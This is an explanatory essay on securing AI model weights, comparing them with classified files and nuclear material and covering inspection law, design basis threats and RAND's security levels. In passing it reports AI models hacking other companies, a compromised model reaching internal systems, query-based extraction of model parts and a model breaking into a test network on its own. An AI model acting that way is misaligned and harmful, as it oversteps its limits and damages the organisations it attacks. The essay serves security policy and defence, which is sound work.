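# How Government Inspections of Classified Contractors and Nuclear Sites Apply to Securing AI Model Weights

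## Classified files, nuclear material and model weights compared

For decades, governments have inspected private companies that hold classified information and sites that hold nuclear material. The inspectors examine buildings, networks, records and staff to judge whether the holder could stop a thief or a spy. Foreign intelligence services have similar reasons to want the model weights held by developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Weights are files of learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone checking how well developers guard these files can borrow from both kinds of inspection, but with some care, because both were designed for assets that differ from a computer file in ways that matter to an inspector.

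### What model weights are

A large language model runs as a very long series of multiplications and additions. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with numbers stored in the model, called weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little over an enormous body of data until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

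The American research organisation RAND (2024) centred its study of AI security on model weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief who has the weights also needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and chips to run it on, and RAND thought that a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

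Model weight files are large, which helps the defender somewhat. Frontier models already ran to terabytes when RAND wrote. Sending one terabyte out of a building takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying such files trivial for someone with "unthrottled access", so the defender's advantage depends heavily on limiting transfer speed.

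### Why a theft cannot be undone

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets outside software send requests to a model on machines the developer controls. They used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. This route stayed open for several weeks. An outside tip arrived in April 2026, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by cancelling a key.

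A thief who has the weights can also change them. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. Arresting the thief would not recover those copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such adversaries would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

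RAND counted one clear case and one more debatable case of a leading model leaking beyond recall, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The leaks don't contradict that finding, because Meta and Mistral had each already given outsiders the file. But the finding offers limited reassurance. The public learned of the leaks because someone posted the models online, whereas a state intelligence service that copied a developer's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the original would still be in place.

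### Why outsiders struggle to check a developer's claims

Developers publish accounts of their security. In May 2025, Anthropic described measures to protect its model weights against non-state attackers, including limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Readers can learn from this account which kinds of control exist, but they would need access to the company's systems to find out whether the rate limit covers every route out or whether an engineer can bypass the two-person rule.

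Other promises are too vague to check even with access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". It gave the developer zero per cent on that criterion because the thresholds were not quantitative. Some developers have made no public security commitments at all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

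In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough against cybercriminals but not against skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, but the developer decides who gets that access, which limits what the public can learn. The outside estimate was probably not far off here, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

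Outsiders have tried other ways of finding out how secure AI companies are. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. A break-in proves that there was one way in, but it does not establish how close the intruders came to the weights. Members of Congress have also sought answers by letter. On 10 August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. A follow-up from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that still lacked a full answer. One was which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach, which bears directly on the security of the weights.

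Some of this reticence is legitimate. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly share some information about their defences, since the detail that would convince an auditor would also help an attacker. Governments hold relevant secrets too. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who argues that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments. Judging the defences well requires both the developer's knowledge of its systems and the government's knowledge of the attackers.

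One remedy is to give a trusted outsider access. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR employee-level access to internal systems, though for reviews of AI safety, a broader subject than securing model weights. Another remedy would be technology that lets an auditor verify a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of developers, describes that technology as immature, since researchers have run mutually confidential evaluations only on a small language model and the methods must become much more efficient before they suit frontier systems. For now, checking requires human inspectors, and governments have long used them where secrecy is unavoidable, giving them access to information withheld from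 the public.

### The agencies that inspect

In the United States, the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) protects classified information that the government releases to contractors. President George H. W. Bush created it by executive order in January 1993 to replace individual agencies' separate programmes. Its rulebook, the NISPOM, is a federal regulation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which the Department of Defense formed in 2019 from three older bodies, does most of the inspecting. It is responsible for an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. DCSA acts for the Department of Defense and 35 other agencies, and carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025.

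Two US agencies oversee nuclear sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors, fuel plants and other civilian holders of nuclear material. The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees security at the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, which it owns and contractors mostly run.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security at civil nuclear sites, and its inspectors assess the security plan that each operator writes for its site.

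The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, writes guidance on protecting nuclear material and organises expert reviews for states that ask for them. Its main text on the subject, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), advises states and their competent authorities (national regulators such as ONR). Operators answer to those regulators, not the IAEA, for their fences and guards.

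### Nuclear security and nuclear safeguards

Nuclear security is the work of stopping theft and sabotage by criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees. The state and the operator are on the same side in this work. The IAEA is better known for a different job, and discussions of AI often confuse the two.

Safeguards are designed for the possibility that the state itself is cheating. A state that has promised to keep its nuclear material out of weapons declares what it holds and where. IAEA inspectors then check the declaration by examining records, measuring stocks and installing seals and cameras. They look for diversion, the secret transfer of declared material to a weapons programme, and for signs of material or activities the state never declared. Safeguards agreements give the IAEA a legal right to inspect, whereas on nuclear security it can only advise.

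An inspection of how a developer guards its weights is comparable to a nuclear security inspection, because the developer would be the victim of a theft, even if it also has a commercial reason to overstate its defences. A counterpart to nuclear safeguards would check whether a state or developer was secretly training or running models in breach of an agreement. The two can overlap in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring all use of a model by confining its weights to a few data centres, which works only if the weights cannot leak and the other party to the agreement can verify this.

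### The three assets side by side

| | Classified files | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it without loss? | Yes | No, a thief has to remove it | Yes |
| Is it in use while guarded? | Yes, by cleared staff, mostly on closed systems | Some is in reactors or processing, some in storage | Yes, often serving the public online |
| How many people and sites need access? | From a handful of people to thousands, across many contractor sites | Limited staff at fixed sites | Few people need to read the whole file; many use the model; several data centres may hold it |
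| Can the owner notice a theft afterwards? | Often not | Usually, if the missing amount exceeds measurement error | Often not, unless logs or network traffic reveal it |
| Does its value fade? | Often, as plans and technology age | Hardly, on a human timescale | Commercially, fast; its capacity for harm stays |
| Who owns it? | The government, as a rule | The state or a licensed operator | The developer |

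Weights resemble classified files in how they can be copied and how theft is detected, so the NISP is a closer model than nuclear regulation for much of what an inspector would do. The second row shows how weights differ from both classified files and nuclear material. A commercial model has to be online at all hours to answer queries from the public, while war plans and plutonium are kept away from the public. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. Cryptographers know from decades of testing that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. AI has no such record, and researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

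A rival can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights file, by training a new model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI say China-based companies are doing this to American frontier models. The new model has its own weights, so even perfect protection of the original file would not prevent distillation. An inspection of weight security therefore covers only some of the ways a rival can obtain a model's abilities.

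The number of people with access is less fixed than the table may suggest. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require permission to read the whole file, and recommends interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy it. A developer that has installed such interfaces can probably greatly reduce the number of people an inspector must worry about.

How fast weights lose their value is less certain. *AI Security Priorities* says a successful theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Recent estimates put the best openly downloadable models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that a competitor already near the front would gain less than that. The gain would be larger for a group that could never have trained such a model. A stolen model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after better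 models have come out.

### When a practice transfers

Each inspection practice should be judged by whether the conditions that make it work also hold for weights, not by how dangerous weights are. A practice from the nuclear field might fail even if weights were as dangerous as plutonium, and it might work even if they were much less dangerous.

Nuclear operators weigh and measure their material because any that has been removed will be missing from the store. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not detect the theft.

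The two-person rule applies better to model weights. After Edward Snowden took many secret documents from the National Security Agency, the agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. The rule works where every sensitive action has to pass through a point at which someone can demand the second approval. Research staff at an AI developer may have many routes to the same file, but the developer can close the routes that bypass this point. An inspector would have to look for such routes before relying on the rule.

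## The legal authority to inspect a private company

An inspector looking for ways around a two-person rule needs to see a developer's buildings, networks and records, but a private company can normally refuse. American contractors agree to inspection by DCSA in exchange for government work, while British nuclear operators are required by statute to accept inspection by ONR. Neither arrangement covers weights that a developer makes for its own business.

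### Contractors agree to inspection

*Executive Order 12829* (1993) made the Secretary of Defense responsible for inspecting contractors that handle classified information, a job DCSA now does. The order alone does not entitle inspectors to enter. Every inspection must follow "the terms of a contract, license, grant, or regulation", and the relevant regulation, the NISPOM, applies to private organisations only if they have accepted access to classified information. DCSA's right of entry therefore depends on documents the company has signed.

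One source of this authority is the classified contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines this as any contract, licence, agreement or grant that requires access to classified information, even if nothing in the contract is secret. The company also signs a security agreement, the Department of Defense's *DD Form 441* (2020), which gives government representatives the right to review, "at reasonable intervals", the procedures, methods and facilities that the company uses to comply with the rules. The agreement is tied to the facility clearance, the government's finding that the company may have access to classified information. A company that refuses a review breaks the agreement and loses the clearance, which ends its classified work.

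That threat is serious for a defence manufacturer, which may earn most of its revenue from such work. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that a firm that does not rely on government contracts can leave the programme if it finds the requirements too burdensome. A developer with mostly commercial customers could do so. The agreement also covers only how a company protects the government's secrets, so a developer that obtains a clearance for defence work gives DCSA no right to inspect the commercial data centres where it keeps its weights.

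### Nuclear operators cannot opt out

The UK's Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from using a site to operate a reactor, or certain other nuclear installations, without a licence. An operator that objects to inspection can close the site, but it cannot refuse inspectors and keep operating. The *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* also require the operator to follow a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and to report intrusions, thefts and unauthorised access to sensitive information within 24 hours. ONR can also direct the operator to adopt particular procedures. Disobeying is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

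The UK Parliament's *Energy Act 2013* lets an authorised inspector enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if delay might harm nuclear security, and bring specialists and equipment. The inspector may question anyone likely to have relevant information, copy documents, and check the operation of computers used in connection with those documents. The power to check computers would matter a great deal at an AI developer, where most of the evidence is in logs and access settings. People under inspection can have a companion present during questioning, prosecutors cannot use their answers against them, and legally privileged documents stay private.

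In the United States, the NRC has similar leverage over civilian nuclear sites because it can suspend or revoke the licences they need to operate.

Regulation 22 of the British regulations closely resembles a law on model weights. It applies to companies that hold software that can be used to enrich uranium, if they work in enrichment or produce, store or transport such software for those who do. The holder must minimise the risk of theft, obey ONR's directions, vet the staff ONR specifies and report any unauthorised access within 24 hours. These duties apply even if the company wrote the software itself and has no government contract or nuclear site licence. A law on weights could copy most of this text, replacing enrichment software with models above some threshold of capability. The regulation exempts information already lawfully made public, and an equivalent exemption for weights would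 exclude models that developers release for anyone to download.

### Why secrecy law does not reach privately made weights

If the US government could classify a developer's weights, the NISP would apply to them without any new law. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, makes classifying them difficult. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall under one of several listed subjects, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The weights of an advanced model could probably pass the last two tests, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security. They normally fail the first, however dangerous the model is, because the developer paid for the training and keeps the file on its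 own or rented computers.

A lower category, controlled unclassified information, does not help either, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes information that a private body holds in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts nuclear information regardless of who owns it. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. New information that fits this definition is restricted without any official decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". A physicist with no government ties who worked out a bomb design at home would have created Restricted Data. In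 2001 the Department of Energy applied the category to parts of a laser enrichment process developed by Silex Systems, a private Australian company.

Model weights are not nuclear data, so the Act does not cover them, except perhaps where someone has trained a model on weapons secrets. Congress could create a similar category for weights, but the rules for Restricted Data would be hard to apply to a commercial product. Every engineer who handled the file would need a clearance, and the developer could hardly run the model on computers that serve the public. The courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately created information as secret from the moment it exists. The government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, before an appeals court could rule.

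The government can, however, control a copy of a model held at one of its own sites. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for work that includes nuclear security. When the copy is on a classified network, the laboratory has to protect the weights under that network's rules. If staff train the model further on secret data, the new weights could be classified. DCSA would probably not inspect the copy, because the White House's 1993 order leaves nuclear secrets to DOE and the NRC, and Los Alamos is a DOE site. None of this gives anyone the right to inspect OpenAI's own copy, and a spy would presumably target whichever copy was easier to steal.

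### Four ways to create a right to inspect

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked to other American industries for examples. They interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity in early 2025 and compared seven sets of security rules. These cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information (the NISP), contractors with unclassified defence information, health records and payment cards. The study also draws on FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies.

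Several of the cases show what happens when legal authority is missing. For years the electricity industry's own body, NERC, ran voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. In the chemical industry, the government's statutory authority over security at high-risk plants expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules.

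Requiring companies to comply was also not enough without independent checks. The Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Health regulators had a similar experience. The payment card industry does use outside scans, but some of the scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Mitch and colleagues could not conclude which kind of regime protects best because there was too little public data on security performance.

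They set out four options for AI:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would pass a law requiring developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. An institute in the Department of Commerce would inspect sites, interview staff and arrange test attacks by government hackers. It could halt training after severe or repeated violations.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Agencies would buy AI only from developers that had passed an audit by an accredited outside assessor. The White House budget office could start this through purchasing policy, without a new law.
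- **Industry certification.** A consortium of developers would set standards and certify members after third-party audits. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its findings.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** The government would offer technical standards, intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting to developers that wanted them.

The table combines the study's ratings with the legal basis on which an inspector would enter.

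| Option | Basis for inspection | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Statute | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Conditions of purchase | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Membership agreement | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | None | Low | Low | Light |

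These ratings are judgements, and they too rest on thin evidence about outcomes. But the legal basis supports the ranking on compliance, since only a statute could make a reluctant developer admit an inspector. Authorisation for federal use would work like the NISP and share its weakness, which is that a developer can avoid the requirements by giving up government business. It would still close a gap. Agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues note that this does not oblige the developers to apply the full set of security controls to the internal systems where they build the models.

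A statute would also have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant when the owner of an Idaho business refused entry. A few closely regulated trades, such as selling liquor or firearms, are exceptions, but AI development is not obviously one of them. Congress would probably have to provide for warrants or create a licence that requires consent to inspection.

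### The law in December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

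The order rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing, and it gives officials no power to inspect how a developer guards its weights. Its conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access, to protect the developer's model while officials have it. The legal news service Mondaq noted that the order leaves details open, including safeguards for weights, and suggested that developers may find the framework hard to refuse in practice, because staying out could damage their reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Even if every developer joined, officials would test the models and learn little about the systems that protect them.

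The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to make developers report to the Department of Commerce. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, these reports had to cover how developers protected their model weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wilson Sonsini also considers covered frontier models strong candidates for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some weights in this way, but the government dropped it in 2025, though the firm expected a replacement. Export controls are a weak basis for inspecting how well a developer guards its weights at home, because they restrict where it may send them.

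In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a broader proposal in Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The draft is a text for comment, so it gives no agency any power.

The European Commission already has some legal authority to inspect private AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this duty, including against American developers that offer their models in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through technical access that may extend to source code, and restrict the model's sale. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever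 is higher. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models include no express right to enter a developer's premises. Commission officials can ask how a developer controls access to its weights and fine it for a false answer, but they would have much more trouble finding a way to reach the weights that the developer itself had overlooked.

### Cost, innovation and state control

Developers already have a commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to train, and several have published security frameworks without being legally required to. Mitch and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, and a company racing its rivals may put off security work that slows it down. Their doubt seems justified for attacks by foreign intelligence services, which are the most expensive to defend against.

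Large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones. Many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already describe the NISP and the defence cybersecurity rules as barriers to government work. Mitch and colleagues would scale the requirements to the computing power used in training. In their example, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face regular audits and government test attacks, those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those below 10²³ would register and certify themselves. The top tier is reasonable, because anyone who can pay for that much computing can pay for an inspection. The other two look far too broad. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so a small firm could face yearly audits over a model that no foreign state would bother to steal, and the lowest tier would cover every smaller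 model. Limiting the law to the top tier would address most of the objection about cost.

Opponents also argue that strict rules would slow American developers while Chinese competitors escaped them. This argument has had influence in Washington. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate in the administration over national security and fears of stifling innovation, before the president chose a voluntary framework. Yet a Chinese company would probably gain more from obtaining an American developer's weights than from a few weeks of American delay. The order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The objection is stronger against a badly staffed inspectorate. FedRAMP's authorisations took so long that some agencies used cloud services without them, and a developer waiting months for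 approval to train a model would have a fair complaint.

The danger of state control is harder to answer. An agency that can enter a developer's offices, read its records and halt its training could use those powers to punish the company for its politics or influence what its models tell the public. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting inspections to the security of weights, reserving suspension for serious failures and letting developers appeal quickly to a court. These limits would protect developers less when the government relied on classified intelligence that they could not see. A company inspected under a contract has a simpler protection because it can leave the contract, but a developer with poor security could also leave to avoid inspection.

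## Defining the attacker and grading what is protected

An inspector with a legal right to enter a site still has to decide whether its security is good enough. Controls that keep criminals away from a model's weights may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Nuclear regulators settle this in advance with a design basis threat (DBT), an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. They also sort nuclear material into categories, so that operators put the most effort into protecting the material most useful to a bomb-maker. Officials also grade classified information by the damage its disclosure would do.

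### How a government writes a design basis threat

Under guidance from the IAEA, the work starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the regulator pool what they know about people who might attack nuclear sites. The authority in charge of the DBT then has five tasks:

1. Pick out the attackers who have the ability, and might have the motive, to cause unacceptable harm.
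2. Group them into types and list each type's numbers, weapons, skills, money and inside help.
3. Adjust the list for policy. Caution about gaps in the intelligence usually raises the assumed abilities, and concern about cost may lower them.
4. Tailor the result to particular sites or activities.
5. Take comments from other agencies and affected parties, then approve the final text.

The officials should ignore a site's existing defences when they choose which attackers it must be able to stop. If they left out a group because the current fence would stop it, the operator could later take down the fence, since no attacker in the design basis threat (DBT) would make it necessary. They should also avoid combining the most dangerous features of every group into one attacker who could never exist.

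The finished design basis threat (DBT) is sensitive because it would show a terrorist group how large a force would be more than the site could handle. A regulator has to share the DBT with operators if they design their own defences, but it can withhold its information about attackers if it prescribes the defences itself. In the UK, the government's energy department issues the DBT with help from intelligence analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline in its regulations and withholds details such as the number of attackers.

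Operators and the regulator turn the DBT into attack scenarios, each with a route, the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance of detection. Suppose the attackers described in the DBT have power tools that could get them to the plutonium store eight minutes after they set off an alarm. If armed police need ten minutes to arrive, the defence fails, and the inspector can say so without arguing about whether such attackers exist. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) call for operators to use the DBT to design, evaluate and test their defences, including through mock attacks.

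The method would work for model weights. A scenario might give the attacker an administrator's password. The inspector would then find out whether one administrator acting alone could copy the weights, and how much of them would leave the network before anyone noticed.

### Nuclear categories

The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sorts nuclear material into three categories, based mainly on how hard it would be to make a bomb from it. The table gives the thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor or that gives off little radiation. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share above the 0.7 per cent found in nature.

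| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
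| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

This is the basis of the graded approach, in which protection rises with the consequences of a theft. Category I material gets the strictest protection, and the IAEA recommends that states base their requirements for it on a DBT. Quantities too small for Category III need only prudent management.

An operator cannot avoid the top category by dividing its stock. In the IAEA's example, two buildings inside the same fence each hold 4 kg of highly enriched uranium. Each store alone would be Category II, but if one group of attackers could take all 8 kg in a single raid, the operator should protect both as Category I. The regulator may make an exception if the buildings have separate protection and different staff.

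The grading also depends on assumptions about the attacker. States may move used reactor fuel down one category if it is so radioactive that a thief handling it would begin to suffer serious harm within an hour. The IAEA now advises states to think carefully before doing this, because some attackers have proved willing to die.

### Classification levels

US officials grade classified information by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under Executive Order 13526, the levels are:

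- **Confidential:** damage to national security.
- **Secret:** serious damage.
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage.

The definitions are vaguer than a weight in kilograms, but they lead to specific measures. A government-approved safe is enough for Secret documents. For Top Secret documents, federal rules also require an extra control, such as a check of the safe by a cleared employee every two hours or an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes. An inspector can check for these measures without deciding how grave the damage would be.

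### Grading a model

Weights need to be graded by the damage they could do, because quantity is a poor guide. Ten copies of a model are not ten times as dangerous as one, although each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. A small file may also hold a more capable model than a large, older one. The grade would have to depend on what the model can do, which is harder to measure than an amount of plutonium. Testers can miss an ability that someone else later brings out with better software, so a developer or regulator would need to repeat the tests and raise the model's grade if necessary. The tests would also have to cover several kinds of harm. President Trump's order of June 2026 selects models by their hacking abilities alone, which could miss a model whose main danger was help with biological weapons.

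The IAEA's rule on divided stocks applies well to model weights. Developers often spread a large model's weights over many machines, and one fragment is of little use to a thief. But if an intruder could collect all the fragments in one operation, each machine needs the same protection as the whole model. A developer could argue for less protection if the fragments were guarded by separate systems and administrators. It could make a similar case for an encrypted copy if it kept the key elsewhere.

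### Spies instead of terrorists

The IAEA lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as potential attackers, and expects states to consider insiders as well. ONR describes insiders as one of the most serious threats to the nuclear industry. Its example of a bomb-builder is a well-resourced terrorist group. Hostile governments get much less attention.

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) explicitly exempts applicants for reactor licences from providing measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The NRC's predecessor adopted the rule in 1967, after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida argued that its designers should prepare for an attack from Cuba. Officials considered defending against such attacks a job for the armed forces. The exemption also appears in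 the NRC's newer reactor rules, according to CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a copy of the regulation checked in May 2026. Operators still have to defend against well-armed terrorists with inside help.

The exemption follows the IAEA's more general advice that each state set a level of attacker ability above which the state, not the operator, has the main responsibility for defence. This rule is sensible for a reactor, since an electricity company cannot shoot down a missile, but it would be a poor one for weights because foreign intelligence services are probably the thieves a developer has most reason to fear. A DBT that left them out would give an inspector little to test. Because a theft of weights cannot be undone, any help from the state, such as intelligence or staff vetting, would have to come before the attack.

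The NISP is a better guide here, because contractors have no equivalent exemption from defending against foreign spies. But its rulebook mostly lists security measures and does not describe an attacker the contractor must defeat.

A nuclear DBT would also have to treat hacking differently if it were adapted to protect weights. In its guidance, the IAEA considers a cyberattack alone "very unlikely" to be enough to remove nuclear material, but one could be enough to copy weights. The IAEA's template already has entries for software tools, influence over suppliers and help from an administrator, which a DBT for weights could reuse.

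### RAND's five security levels

The closest equivalent to a design basis threat (DBT) for model weights is in the 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The study defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, and estimates the resources behind one operation at each level.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
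| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

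The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* notes that the RAND team also mapped 38 attack methods and estimated the feasibility of each. An inspector could build scenarios from that list. The levels do not specify which attacker a given developer must stop, because no government has chosen one. They also cover only weights, but a later RAND report proposes five matching levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better models. These insights are harder to contain because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads.

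The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has drafted requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly concerns a developer close to automating its own AI research. It would require the developer to keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, so the developer could not serve the public from that network.

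The draft also has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which a developer assigns to jobs according to their access to these models and to critical infrastructure. Higher levels require deeper vetting. Ordinary corporate staff are at SenL-1. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always do so in pairs.

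These levels resemble security clearances more than classification levels, because they grade people's access rather than the harm a stolen model could do. The models themselves fall into only two groups, those that need SL5 protection and those that do not, and each developer decides where to divide them. The developer's own security chief or site security manager also approves the building. An inspector who accepted both decisions would be checking the company against a standard it had largely set for itself.

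### How quickly the description goes out of date

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's principles describe a UK design basis threat that the government reviews every year and revises every three years. The hacking capabilities available to anyone with a computer have been changing much faster.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute, which is part of the UK government, had reviewed the network's security design and not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's much easier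 test network until April.

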